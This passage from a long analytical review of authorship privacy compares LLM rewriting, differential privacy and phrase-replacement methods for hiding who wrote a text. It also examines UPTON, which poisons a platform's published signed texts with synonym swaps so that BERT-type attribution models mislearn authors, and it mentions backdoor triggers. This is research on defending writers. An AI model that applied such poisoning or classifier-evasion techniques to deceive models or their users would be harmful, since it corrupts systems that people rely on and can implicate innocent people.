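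The choice of rewriter made a bigger difference. With MiniCPM3, a 4-billion-parameter model, the same method lowered F1 on the blogs only to 49.46. MiniCPM3 also kept more of the original wording, with a BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences from 0 to 1) of 0.21, compared with 0.02 for Llama. If GPT-4o and Claude also reused more of the original wording, that would explain why they protected people less in Wang's test, and model size would have little to do with it.

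### Replacing phrases and adjusting style elements

Other tools change selected parts of a text. ALISON (2024) ranks phrases by how strongly they mark an author's style and replaces the most revealing ones. It ranks them with its own classifier, which uses sequences of characters and parts of speech, so the writer doesn't need the attacker's model. In Khan and colleagues' test, it lowered the attacker's F1 on the blogs to 29.53, almost as far as their own method did, even though the attacker's model was of a very different kind from ALISON's classifier. ALISON's edits transferred much better than Mutant-X's had, perhaps because it replaces whole phrases. However, they made the text less fluent, raising its perplexity from 41 to 368.

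StyleRemix (2024) adjusts seven qualities of style: formality, length, sentiment, complexity, concreteness, directness and narrativity (how much a text reads like a story). It does this with LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights that push a language model's output in one direction, such as towards more formal prose. Someone who writes short, casual posts could increase length and formality, leave the rest alone, and know what had changed. But a fixed list misses other habits. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* reports the most revealing feature of each of 25 writers, and for 13 of them it was a form of punctuation, which is not one of the seven qualities.

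JAMDEC (2024) extracts keywords from a text, uses a small language model to generate many varied versions that contain them, and filters out the poor ones. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, found that JAMDEC's output often drifted from the original meaning. For example, its version of a Reddit user's text about a parent's illness lost the diagnosis. It was also slow, taking about 120 hours on three graphics processors to rewrite 8,000 blog posts, compared with under six hours for the paper's own method.

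### Random noise and differential privacy

The evidence for these methods comes from tests against particular attackers. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker. A randomised program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two inputs X and X′ that differ in one element and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

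The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For a single document, researchers usually apply the rule to any two texts the writer might have submitted, so a given output must be almost equally likely from either text.

Suppose an attacker thinks two drafts are equally likely to be the source of a published rewrite. If the rewrite was produced with a privacy budget of ε and δ = 0, the attacker can be at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure of either draft after reading it. That limit is 73% for ε = 1 and practically 100% for ε = 25, the smallest budget that Khan and colleagues tested.

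DP-Prompt (2023) applies differential privacy to paraphrasing. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word and picking one of the more likely ones. DP-Prompt keeps the scores within a fixed range and picks more randomly, which limits how much the original text can influence each word. The privacy budget sets this limit, and a smaller budget makes the choice of words more random.

With budgets of 250 and 100, F1 on the blogs fell only from 66.45 to 60.60 and 58.10, yet perplexity rose from 41 to more than 900. A budget of 25 cut F1 to 7.13, about what guessing would give, but produced the unpublishable text described earlier. Khan and colleagues also tried removing the cap on the scores, which voids the guarantee. This changed F1 by less than a point at the two larger budgets, so whatever protection those budgets gave didn't depend on the guarantee.

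The differential privacy guarantee limits what the rewrite reveals about the input text, but it does not affect the signed texts the attacker already holds. Privacy budgets add up with repeated use, so 16 rewrites at ε = 1 amount to ε = 16, where e^ε is about 8.9 million. They also add up over the words of a text when the noise applies to each word separately, as in DP-Prompt.

A guarantee can also cover just one step of a longer process. Ma and colleagues' method picks one of five summaries of each text before rewriting it, and an optional setting adds noise to the scores that decide the pick. They state that the guarantee applies only to this choice, not to the summary's wording or the finished text.

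Strict differential privacy also hides what a person has to report along with her writing style, because it requires the distribution of outputs to be nearly the same whatever the input. A complaint rewritten under a strict privacy budget could tell readers very little about what the managers had done.

### Weighing privacy against quality

To compare methods, Khan and colleagues use a measure called relative gain:

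γ = S_p / S_o − A_p / A_o

S is similarity to the original and A is the attacker's F1. The subscript o marks the original text and p the protected one, so S_o is 1. For the profile method on the blogs,

γ = 0.702 − 26.02 / 66.45 = 0.702 − 0.392 = 0.31

The rewrite kept 70% of the similarity and reduced the attacker's F1 to 39% of its original value. An unaltered text has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0. A negative gain means that a method reduced similarity by a larger proportion than it reduced the attacker's F1.

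By this formula, DP-Prompt with a budget of 25 wins, with 0.589 − 7.13 / 66.45 = 0.48, even though nobody could read the result. Khan and colleagues therefore added a version that takes account of perplexity, P:

γ_f = ½ × (S_p / S_o + min(P_o / P_p, 1)) − A_p / A_o

For DP-Prompt this gives ½ × (0.589 + 41 / 8,770) − 0.107 = 0.19. For the profile method it gives ½ × (0.702 + 41 / 42.47) − 0.392 = 0.44, and the order reverses.

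| Method (blogs) | Similarity | F1 | Perplexity | Gain | Fluency-aware gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-Prompt, ε = 25 | 0.589 | 7.13 | 8,770 | 0.482 | 0.190 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 100 | 0.812 | 58.10 | 928 | −0.062 | −0.446 |
| ALISON | 0.704 | 29.53 | 368 | 0.260 | −0.037 |
| Profile, with Llama 3.2 | 0.702 | 26.02 | 42 | 0.310 | 0.442 |
| Profile, with MiniCPM3 | 0.820 | 49.46 | 62 | 0.076 | −0.001 |

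The plain formula, applied to the neutral-style prompt, gives 0.33 on the blogs and 0.45 on the reviews, slightly more than the profile method's 0.31 and 0.44. This is another reason to doubt that the profile adds much.

Both formulas treat losing a tenth of the similarity as exactly as bad as leaving the attacker another tenth of F1. Writers may weigh the two differently. Someone posting restaurant reviews under a pseudonym may not mind if a sentence changes its meaning slightly, but a whistleblower could be in serious trouble if a bad paraphrase makes an allegation false.

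### Some writers get much less protection than others

The figures so far are averages over authors, which can hide large differences between individuals. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* studies 25 writers, each with their own verification model, a BERT fine-tuned to recognise that person's reviews or blog posts. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 paraphrased the texts with a prompt to hide the author's identity.

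On average, BERT's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.63 with GPT-4 and to 0.50 with Llama. But Llama lowered it by less than 0.20 for eight of the 25 writers and by more than 0.75 for another eight. One IMDb reviewer's score fell from 0.99 to 0.00, while a Yelp reviewer's fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. GPT-4 lowered the score by less than 0.20 for 14 writers.

The same person could also be safe with one rewriter and exposed with the other. One Yelp reviewer's score was 0.04 after rewriting with Llama and 0.84 with GPT-4, while another's was 0.65 with Llama and 0.05 with GPT-4. Llama's lower average may partly reflect looser paraphrasing, but the experiment did not measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning.

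Targeting each writer's most revealing habit helped a little. GPT-4 changed the habit for 22 of the 25 writers. Averaged over all 25, the F1 of a logistic regression on style features fell from 0.54 with the general prompt to 0.47 with the targeted one. With Llama, it was about 0.40 with either prompt. One IMDb reviewer's F1 was still 0.97 after GPT-4 had cut the quotation marks that were the reviewer's most revealing habit, presumably because the regression could still use many other habits.

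A writer can't tell from published averages which group she belongs to. She could test this by training a surrogate model on her own signed texts and other people's, then checking whether it still attributes the rewritten text to her. If it does, that is a clear warning, but a miss is only weak reassurance because the result may not transfer to the attacker's model.

### When the attacker also uses a language model

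An attacker can use a language model to imitate the author or to judge whether she wrote a text. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025) studied both uses together with obfuscation. They ran four commercial models on speeches by US presidents, posts on the question-and-answer site Quora, and essays by ordinary people.

OpenAI's o3-mini was the most accurate judge, at 89% on unaltered writing. Its accuracy fell to between 51% and 62% on text obfuscated by DeepSeek-V3, depending on the dataset and on whether the rewriter knew personal details such as the author's name and field. On text obfuscated by Gemini 2.0, its accuracy was between 60% and 76%.

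Nguyen and colleagues then alternated imitation and obfuscation for five rounds. Each imitation brought the text partway back towards the author's style, and each obfuscation pushed it away. Obfuscation had the stronger effect, so imitation recovered less of that style as the rounds went on. Personal details made the most difference for the presidents, probably because the models had already learned how they spoke. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lesser-known people are easier to hide.

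The partial recovery may be less useful to an attacker than it seems. A model that has seen a suspect's writing can push any text towards that suspect's style, whoever wrote it. The attacker would have to show that imitating the true author produces a closer match than imitating an innocent colleague does.

The experiment also makes obfuscation look more effective than it would be in practice. Nguyen and colleagues score a rewrite higher the less vocabulary it shares with the author's texts and the less predictable its words are, so garbled text would do well on both measures. They also had no human readers check the results. After several rounds, speeches that had covered elections, war and jobs became generic and repetitive. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, consistently gave the obfuscated versions a low chance of being human-written. A journalist or regulator might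 take a complaint less seriously if it looks machine-written.

### Linking many rewritten texts by one person

People who post anonymously often do so more than once. If they reuse a pseudonym, the attacker can study the posts together, and traces too faint to notice in one post can add up.

Suppose a rewriter brings most people's use of "however" to 5 per 1,000 words but leaves one author at 6. In a single 500-word post, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about 3.2 in either direction (one standard deviation, if the counts follow the Poisson distribution), which hides a difference of 1. Averaging over 16 posts reduces the chance variation to about 0.8, and the difference starts to become detectable. An attacker who combines hundreds of such features can then identify the author among many candidates.

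Ma and colleagues measured this effect on posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users. They split each user's posts into two sets, rewrote both, and used LUAR, a neural model of writing style, to try to match sets by the same author. The table gives the share of users whose other set was among LUAR's top eight matches. Random guessing would succeed 3.2% of the time. KiP is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to hide an author's style, and AAST is Ma and colleagues' own method.

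| Posts in each set | Original posts | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 38.4% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 27.2% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |

JAMDEC looked nearly safe when the attacker compared single posts, but it failed to protect three in four people when the attacker had 16. RUPTA, which rewrites texts with an ordinary language model, did worse, leaving at least 98% of people linkable at 16 posts.

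AAST deals with the problem by choosing all the rewrites for a person together. It first summarises each post, and a language model then writes four new versions from the summary. AAST discards the two that are closest to the original in style. It then goes through the posts one at a time and picks the version with the lowest value of

L = 0.6 × (similarity to the author's other set) − 0.4 × (similarity to other people's sets)

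The similarity to other people's sets is averaged over the eight nearest. Suppose one version would make the anonymous set 0.80 similar to the author's other set and 0.70 similar to other people's, while another would make it 0.70 and 0.65. The scores are 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.20 and 0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.16, so AAST chooses the second version, which has the lower score. Among versions with nearly equal scores, it chooses the one whose character sequences least resemble those in the author's other set.

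Joint selection helped somewhat. Without it, the share of linkable people at 16 posts rose from 60.7% to 75.1%, about the same as for JAMDEC, while the meaning and grammar scores hardly changed. The table favours AAST because LUAR also guided the selection, but AAST still did better than JAMDEC against an independent attacker that counted character and word sequences. With 16 posts, this attacker placed the right set in its top eight for 79.2% of people when the posts were original, 39.8% after JAMDEC and 22.4% after AAST.

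This test fits someone who runs two anonymous accounts and rewrites the posts on both. For the employee with a signed blog, the attacker would instead compare her rewritten complaints with unaltered writing. In a second experiment, closer to her case, Ma and colleagues rewrote the tweets of 500 journalists and tried to match them to the same journalists' unaltered news articles, then did the reverse. The right journalist was among the top eight candidates 5% to 8% of the time with AAST, 7% to 11% with JAMDEC and 8% to 15% with KiP, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Tweets and articles differ a lot even when one person writes both, so matching two blogs would probably be easier.

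Similar results hold for text that language models write from scratch. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, built a paraphraser that made single machine-written documents pass as human, but detectors could again distinguish its output from human writing when given more documents. Writers can make it harder to group their posts by using a new username for each one, as long as the posts' contents don't connect them.

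### Removing style and removing content

Khan and colleagues warn that F1 can fall because content has gone missing, and the warning applies to their own results. Across the three prompts they compared, the better a prompt hid authors, the more of the distinctive vocabulary it lost, on both the blogs and the reviews. They suspect that the classifier was relying partly on content.

Ma and colleagues' method has an optional step that replaces usernames, links, email addresses, hashtags, numbers and emojis with placeholders. With this step, the share of linkable Reddit users at 16 posts fell from 63.7% to 13.5%, and the score for preserved meaning fell from 72.6 to 50.6 out of 100. The drop in linkable users suggests that much of the identifying information that survived the rewriting was in small surface details, which writers can look for themselves. Some of these details are habits and others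 are facts, so the result doesn't cleanly separate style from content.

Larger facts are harder to hide. AAST keeps the main events of each post by design. One Reddit user's rewritten posts still mentioned a parent's named illness, a loss of religious faith and an early return from a mission. A friend could recognise the user from that combination, whatever the writing style.

The employee's complaint has the same problem. A language model could turn "The managers hid the report because they feared a big fine" into "Management concealed the document to avoid a costly penalty". The new sentence changes nearly every word but still shows that the writer knew about the report. If only four people knew, the firm has a short list of suspects without using an attribution model. Software can't determine which facts the firm can trace, so she has to decide what to leave out before rewriting.

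She also has to check the result against her draft, because a style rewrite can change the facts. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a blogger mentioned an article on "human stupidity", and the rewrite changed this to "human behavior patterns". The same softening could turn an allegation that managers hid a report into a remark about how the firm handles documents.

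## Altering signed texts before publication so that models mislearn their authors

So far the employee has protected herself by changing her complaint, but this doesn't affect what the firm has learned from her blog. Wang and colleagues built UPTON to alter the signed texts of every author on a publishing site at once, partly because obfuscation requires each writer to disguise one text at a time.

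### What the platform can see and change

The defender is a platform such as Medium or Facebook. It receives posts from all its users, edits them and publishes them under the users' real names. It has no access to the attacker's model or to the anonymous texts, which people may post elsewhere or may not have written yet.

This is clean-label poisoning, because the real names have to stay on the texts. Wang and colleagues rejected backdoor poisoning, in which the defender plants a rare string such as "wzy" in many training texts so that the model misclassifies later texts that contain it. Readers would see the nonsense string in the published posts, and the anonymous writer would have to include it in her complaint.

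The protection a platform can achieve depends on what the attacker already has. In a cold start, the attacker has no unaltered texts by the author. In a warm start, the attacker has some and may have trained a good model on them. In incremental release, the platform keeps publishing altered posts in batches and the attacker keeps retraining, which is closest to how a real site works.

Wang and colleagues describe cold start as someone joining a platform and posting for the first time, which they call rare. Their experiment tests an easier case for the platform. It starts with between 600 and 30,000 texts, trains a surrogate on them, alters them all and releases them together. A platform with only one post by a newcomer can't train a surrogate on her style. It would have to hold back her early posts until it had enough, or publish them without knowing which habits to change.

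### Finding the words to replace

The platform trains a BERT classifier on the unaltered posts as its surrogate, F_B. For each text t_i by author y_i, it then looks for a small change δ_i that makes the surrogate wrong:

maximise Σ L(F_B(t_i + δ_i), y_i)

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the named author a low probability. This is the search a test-time obfuscator makes, except that the altered text then becomes training data. The platform can also choose a particular wrong author, y*_i, and pull the text towards that person:

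minimise Σ L(F_B(t_i + δ_i), y*_i)

Suppose the surrogate gives the employee a probability of 0.90 for one of her posts and gives the chosen colleague 0.05. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so the loss for the colleague starts at 3.0. If replacing "glad" with "happy" raises the colleague's probability to 0.20, the loss falls to 1.6. If replacing "film" with "movie" then raises it to 0.55, the loss falls to 0.6 and the surrogate predicts the colleague as the author.

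To find such replacements, UPTON uses TextFooler, an existing program for fooling text classifiers:

1. It ranks the words of the text by how much they matter to the surrogate's prediction.
2. Starting with the most important word, it tries synonyms that are the same part of speech.
3. It rejects synonyms that move the meaning too far, which it checks by comparing vectors from a language model called the Universal Sentence Encoder.
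4. It carries on down the list until the surrogate names the wrong author.

UPTON keeps the text readable by leaving stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", unchanged. If the search fails, UPTON tries again, then accepts a version attributed to any wrong author. If that also fails, it publishes the original.

The edits can be light. In one film review, UPTON changed "glad" to "happy", "while" to "when", and one instance of "film" to "movie". When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to polish the same review and conceal its author, it rewrote the whole review and turned "three blonde daughters" into a "trio of fair-haired daughters". They argue that people publishing under their own names won't accept that much change, and that running a large language model on every post would cost a platform too much. They don't report how well an attribution model does after training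 on GPT-3.5's versions, so heavy rewriting of signed texts might hide authors better than UPTON does.

UPTON also takes time to run, about 17 seconds per text according to an earlier draft by Wang and colleagues. A platform can process many posts in parallel, but each writer would still wait that long for their own.

### Whose style to move a text towards

The wrong author matters a great deal, and Wang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one.

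The simplest rule is to accept any other author as the target. The search then stops as soon as a text crosses the nearest boundary in the surrogate's feature space. One of the employee's posts may end up just inside a colleague's region and the next just inside someone else's. Together, the altered posts still surround her original writing, so a model trained on them can estimate fairly well where her writing lies.

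Another option is to pick a random target author for each text. This forces larger changes, because the random author may write quite differently. But it scatters the employee's posts across the whole space, and a model that has already learned her style can treat scattered points as noise. The altered texts also read badly. In one film review altered this way, "Butch knows best" became "Butch knows considerably", and "the pleasure of meeting" became "the pleasure of merging".

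UPTON's own method, class-wide poisoning, picks one target for each author and moves all of that author's texts there. For each author u, it does the following:

1. It takes 100 of u's texts at random.
2. It alters each one until the surrogate names anyone other than u.
3. It counts which wrong author came up most often, and makes that person the target u*.
4. It alters every text by u until the surrogate names u*.

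The majority vote finds u's closest neighbour, so the edits in step 4 can be small. They are meant to make all the authors change places, as A and B did in the "however" example, so that the model attributes the employee's unaltered complaint to whoever's altered texts now fall in her old region.

Wang and colleagues can't have used 100 texts per author in every test, because one dataset had about 60 training texts per author and some authors in the warm-start tests had only about 30. Presumably they used all the texts available, which makes the choice of neighbour less reliable for people who write little.

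### Some authors may not get a replacement

The majority rule doesn't guarantee a complete exchange, because two authors can have the same nearest neighbour, and then nobody moves into the region that one of them left. In the "however" model, suppose authors A, B and C use the word 2, 4 and 9 times per 1,000 words. A's nearest neighbour is B, B's is A, and C's is also B, so nobody moves into C's region. The edits also stop just after the surrogate's prediction changes, so the texts don't reach the neighbour's average.

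| Author | Usual rate | Target | Signed texts after editing | Model names for an unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B | 3.2 | B |
| B | 4 | A | 2.8 | A |
| C | 9 | B | 6 | C |

A and B are safe because their signed texts have swapped places. C's signed texts have moved from 9 to 6, far enough for the surrogate to classify them as B's. But an anonymous text by C at 9 is still closer to 6 than to 3.2 or 2.8, so the attacker's model attributes it to C even though the platform has edited all of C's posts.

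A fixed rotation would avoid this. If A moves towards B, B towards C and C towards A, the signed texts end up at about 3.2, 6.7 and 2.8, and the model gets all three authors wrong. But C's rate then has to fall from 9 to 2.8 instead of to 6, which takes many more edits. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of rotation on images, where small changes to pixels are nearly invisible and the extra distance matters little. A platform altering prose has to choose between protecting everyone and keeping the edits light.

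It isn't known how often UPTON leaves someone in C's position, because Wang and colleagues report only one accuracy figure per dataset. An accuracy of 39% among ten people could mean that the attacker identifies each of them about four times in ten, or always identifies four of them and never the other six. Blog hosts would want to know which before promising their users protection.

### Results at cold start

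Wang and colleagues used two sets of IMDb film reviews, one by 10 authors and one by 62, along with emails by 100 employees of the energy company Enron and 772 opinion articles by ten contributors to *The Western Journal*, a news site. The attackers were RoBERTa and DistilBERT, two language models related to BERT, which were fine-tuned for the task. The test texts were unaltered, as the writer's anonymous text would be. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on them.

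| Dataset | Guessing | No edits | Any other author | Random author per text | One neighbour per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Journal, 10 authors | 10% | 76.87% | 70.14% | 59.41% | 29.39% |
| IMDb, 10 authors | 10% | 98.65% | 74.53% | 68.45% | 39.02% |
| IMDb, 62 authors | 1.6% | 95.23% | 77.48% | 71.41% | 31.27% |
| Enron, 100 authors | 1% | 89.93% | 66.36% | 65.10% | 34.55% |

Class-wide poisoning lowered accuracy much more than the alternatives on every dataset. DistilBERT's results were similar, with accuracy between 34.79% and 36.74% after class-wide poisoning. The poisoned texts also stayed close to the originals, with an average BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context, of 95% to 97%, against 90% to 93% for random targets. Wang and colleagues also report a second similarity measure, but its figures repeat BERTScore results for other datasets,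 probably because of a copying error, so they add no evidence.

Wang and colleagues call an accuracy of about 35% impractical for an attacker, which is hard to accept for the larger groups. With ten authors, 39.02% is about four times chance, but 31.27% with 62 authors is about 19 times chance, and 34.55% with 100 authors is about 35 times. A firm that could correctly attribute nearly a third of anonymous texts among 62 employees would find that useful as a lead. Wang and colleagues don't report top-five accuracy.

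The remaining accuracy also suggests that the styles were only partly exchanged. A full exchange would push accuracy below chance, as it does in the "however" table for two authors. Fowl and colleagues got this result with images by altering every training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier trained on the altered pictures scored 6.25% on normal pictures, compared with 94.56% for one trained on the originals and 10% for guessing. When they moved all the dog pictures towards cats, the trained model classified normal cats as dogs. Relabelling the altered pictures with the classes they had been moved towards raised accuracy to 75.69%, so they contained useful information under the wrong labels.

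UPTON's 29% to 39% is far from that. Some authors may be in C's position, some edits may work on the surrogate but not on RoBERTa, and the attacker's model may have learned from habits that UPTON doesn't alter. We can't tell from the published results which of these explanations apply.

### Results when the attacker already has clean texts

In the warm-start tests, Wang and colleagues first gave the attacker some unaltered texts (1,000 for the ten IMDb reviewers) and then released altered ones. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after class-wide poisoning, by the share of all texts that the platform had altered.

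| Share altered | Western Journal | IMDb, 10 authors | IMDb, 62 authors | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.87% | 98.65% | 95.23% | 89.93% |
| 25% | 41.58% | 58.01% | 49.39% | 54.80% |
| 50% | 35.75% | 41.64% | 43.00% | 38.11% |
| 75% | 32.86% | 36.18% | 39.45% | 32.16% |

The other strategies gave almost no protection here. With random targets, accuracy on the 62 IMDb authors was 95.86% even when 75% of the texts were altered, slightly higher than with no edits at all. Wang and colleagues think that these weak edits made the attacker's model more robust.

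With incremental release, the attacker's RoBERTa was retrained on successive batches of altered posts. For the 62 IMDb authors, its accuracy fell to 36.34% after 10,000 altered reviews, while the other two strategies left it at around 95%.

Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. The row with no altered texts repeats the cold-start results, which come from models trained on several times as much text, so the attacker's true starting accuracy isn't reported. It was probably close to those results, since the weaker strategies left accuracy near them. The stated sizes also rule out some of the shares in the table. With 310 clean Western Journal articles, a 75% share of altered texts would need 930 altered articles, but the whole dataset has only 772. Wang and colleagues must have used fewer clean articles there, which would make the attack harder for reasons unrelated to the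 edits. The ten-author IMDb results don't have this problem.

Those results are surprising. With 25% altered, the attacker still had 1,000 clean reviews alongside about 333 altered ones, yet his accuracy fell by 40 points. Fowl and colleagues found no such drop with images. When half of the CIFAR-10 pictures were clean, a model trained on everything scored 92.20% and a model trained on only the clean half scored 92.48%, so the altered pictures neither helped nor noticeably hurt the model.

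The order of training may explain the difference. Fowl and colleagues' model was trained on clean and altered pictures mixed together. In the earlier draft of UPTON, a warm start means continuing to train an existing model on the altered texts, which tends to overwrite what the model learned before. If so, an attacker who trained a fresh model on his old and new texts together might keep most of his accuracy. No one has tried this with text, and it would take only a small change to the experiment.

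### Spelling correction and other language models

Wang and colleagues also found that an attacker couldn't clean the texts with NeuSpell, a spelling corrector that can remove some attacks on text classifiers. On the ten IMDb authors, accuracy was 24.70% after correction. The published paper doesn't name the attacker's model, but the earlier draft names BERT and gives its accuracy without correction as 27.24%. On the Western Journal articles, accuracy was 40.60% after correction, compared with 75.07% for unaltered articles.

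Resistance to spelling correction is weak evidence of UPTON's robustness, because UPTON replaces correctly spelled words with other correctly spelled words and so introduces no misspellings to correct. The spelling corrector NeuSpell made about 0.13 corrections per IMDb review whether or not UPTON had altered the review.

The transfer test is more informative. Wang and colleagues used each of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT as the surrogate against each of the others as the attacker on the ten IMDb authors, and accuracy was between 33% and 45% in all six pairings. The labels in their results seem to swap the two roles, but the range is the same either way. The platform therefore doesn't need to guess which of these models the attacker uses. The three are similar, though, since DistilBERT is a compressed copy of BERT and RoBERTa has essentially the same design with more training.

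### Habits that UPTON leaves in the text

UPTON skips stop words, which helps readers, but function words are the oldest evidence in attribution, and most of them are stop words. The employee's "of" and "to", or a habit like Hamilton's "upon", would stay in her posts at nearly their usual rates. The rates might change slightly, because the stop-word list doesn't cover every function word, and UPTON replaces "while" with "when", for example. UPTON also keeps the sequence of parts of speech, so sentence structure survives.

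An attacker who trains a simple classifier on function words alone would therefore have almost the same training data as if the platform had done nothing. In Wang's 2025 test of rewriting tools, such a classifier identified the author of the original texts about two times in three, but it had long samples to learn from and would probably do worse on short film reviews. UPTON reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 31.27% among 62 authors, so it's plausible that the function-word classifier would beat RoBERTa on altered texts, though no experiment has tested this.

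A more sophisticated attacker could hide topic words from his model. In *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion*, Stamatatos masked the parts of a text that reflect its subject before measuring style, which improved existing attribution methods. Applied to UPTON's output, the masking might also remove many of the synonyms the platform had swapped in, because most of them are content words. This too is a guess, but the attacker wouldn't need to know that the platform had altered anything. He might mask topic words only to stop his model confusing authors with subjects.

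Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker will use a BERT-type model because such models were the most accurate available. They did not test support vector machines, random forests, or models that compare styles without training on the authors in question. The last omission is probably the most serious. LUAR, the style model that recognised Reddit users from their rewritten posts, learns from other people's writing how to place texts by the same person close together. An attacker who uses it only has to compare the employee's blog with the complaint, without training on the blog, so the altered posts can't corrupt his model. The edits could still mislead him if they moved her blog away from her complaint in LUAR's feature space, but UPTON chose them to change a BERT classifier's decisions, and a few synonyms per post may not move the blog far.

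### A wrong answer that is always the same person

When UPTON works as intended, the model's errors concentrate on particular candidates. It attributes text in the employee's old style, including her own, to whichever author's edited texts were moved into her region. If the firm runs several of her anonymous complaints through its model, it may get the same innocent colleague every time and take the agreement as confirmation. Fowl and colleagues saw the same pattern in images, where their poisoned models confused exactly the pairs of classes that the edits had linked. Test-time obfuscation can also point to an innocent person, but the writer can check on a surrogate model whom she is implicating. Under UPTON, the platform decides who is implicated, and neither she nor the colleague knows.

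The regularity also makes UPTON risky to combine with obfuscation. A tool like Mutant-X tends to push a text over the nearest border, and UPTON chooses the neighbouring author across that border as its target. So if the employee runs an obfuscator on her complaint, it may well land where her altered blog posts now sit, and the firm's model would attribute it to her. This is the case in the last row of the earlier "however" table. Wang and colleagues tested only unaltered anonymous texts, so they couldn't have seen this effect.

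### An attacker who keeps the old model

Wang and colleagues conclude that UPTON works even on models that have already learned from clean texts. This warm-start result is the best argument for UPTON, since most people who need protection have already published. But the protection works only if the attacker replaces the accurate model with the degraded one.

With the ten IMDb reviewers, the attacker's model is right about 98% of the time before the platform alters any reviews. When he continues training it on the altered reviews, its accuracy falls to 58% or 36%. He can easily detect the drop by testing the updated model on a few old clean reviews that he set aside, and if he saved a copy of the model before the update, he can go back to it and lose nothing.

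In the earlier draft by Wang and colleagues, the attacker saved an update only if it raised his accuracy. Whether that rule protects him depends on which texts he uses to measure accuracy. A poisoned model does well on altered texts because it learned from them, so an attacker who tests on recent, altered posts would accept the update, while one who tests on old, unaltered posts would reject it.

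*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) makes the general argument against this kind of defence in the case of photographs. Tools such as Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, slightly change a person's pictures before she posts them, so that a face recognition model trained on them won't recognise her in normal pictures. The paper treats this as a game in which, each round, users post altered pictures, the trainer collects them, and either side may change its methods. Users can't change pictures that the trainer already has. The trainer can choose which rounds to learn from, so once he has data that gives him a working model, he can ignore everything that arrives later, and better alterations won't help anyone whose pictures he can already use.

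A patient attacker doesn't even need clean data, because he can wait for newer models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that newer face recognition models could learn from pictures that had defeated older ones. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a model published in March 2021 made it ineffective. The trainer knew nothing about Fawkes and had only switched to a newer model. UPTON's edits target the BERT family, and nobody has published a test of a newer language model trained on them. An author whose clean texts no attacker has is safe from the retained model, but her altered posts must also mislead every model that anyone builds later.

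The argument also applies to writing, with some differences. A face changes slowly, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a model that learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise it at 30. Writing style probably changes faster, so an old attribution model may lose accuracy as the author ages or changes jobs. An attacker also has to update his model to add people, such as new employees, and the platform's edits could still protect them. He has little reason to update it for someone with a long public record, since extra articles added little after the first few hundred in Zhang and Zhang's tests. He could also train on that person's unaltered texts from another site. UPTON covers only what one platform publishes, and Wang and colleagues themselves point out that people often write on several.

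The objection is strongest when the attacker uses a commercial language model that learned the writer's style in pretraining. As Desai and colleagues point out, the writer can do nothing about what is already in such a model's weights.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that these tools can leave people worse off, because someone who trusts the alteration may post photographs she would otherwise have kept offline. Similarly, a person who plans to leak documents one day might start a signed blog because the host promises to make it unattributable, and so give future attackers a large sample of their writing.

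An employee who rewrites her complaint has a milder version of the same problem. She can tailor the rewrite to the attribution tools available when she posts it, but the firm can save the complaint and try later models on it.

### No second study so far

Wang and colleagues published UPTON in December 2023, and as of November 2026 no other team appears to have tested whether altering signed texts can make attribution models mislearn who wrote them. The evidence for the approach comes from this one study, which used four datasets and three closely related models.

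In the closest later work, Ma and colleagues also choose the changes to all of an account's texts together, but to make it harder to link the account to the person's other writing, not to mislead a model in training. Dilworth's *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic character that resembles "h", and describes its goal as poisoning attribution systems. But the experiment measures how the swaps affect a text's style statistics, without training an attribution model on the altered texts. An attacker could also undo these swaps more easily than UPTON's synonyms, by converting the characters back with a short program. Other work on text that resists learning in general, including *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) and *TextCloak* (2026), aims to stop companies from fine-tuning models on people's data, not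 to hide who wrote it.

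## Whether altered training text still works against an attacker who prepares for it

UPTON is one of a family of methods that alter data so that a model gains little from training on it. Researchers call the result unlearnable data, or unlearnable text when the data is writing. Most research on these methods concerns tasks other than attribution, but it covers many more models than the UPTON study did, and some of it tests attackers who know about the edits. It therefore gives some idea of how a defence like UPTON would hold up.

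### Planting an easy shortcut

UPTON makes each text look as if someone else wrote it. Most unlearnable text instead makes the true label easier to predict. A model learns whatever lowers its training error fastest, so if every label comes with an obvious marker, the model learns the marker and little else. It then fails on new text that lacks the marker.

The defender finds the edits by solving a min-min problem:

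min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ min over η_i of L(f_θ(x_i ∘ η_i), y_i) ]

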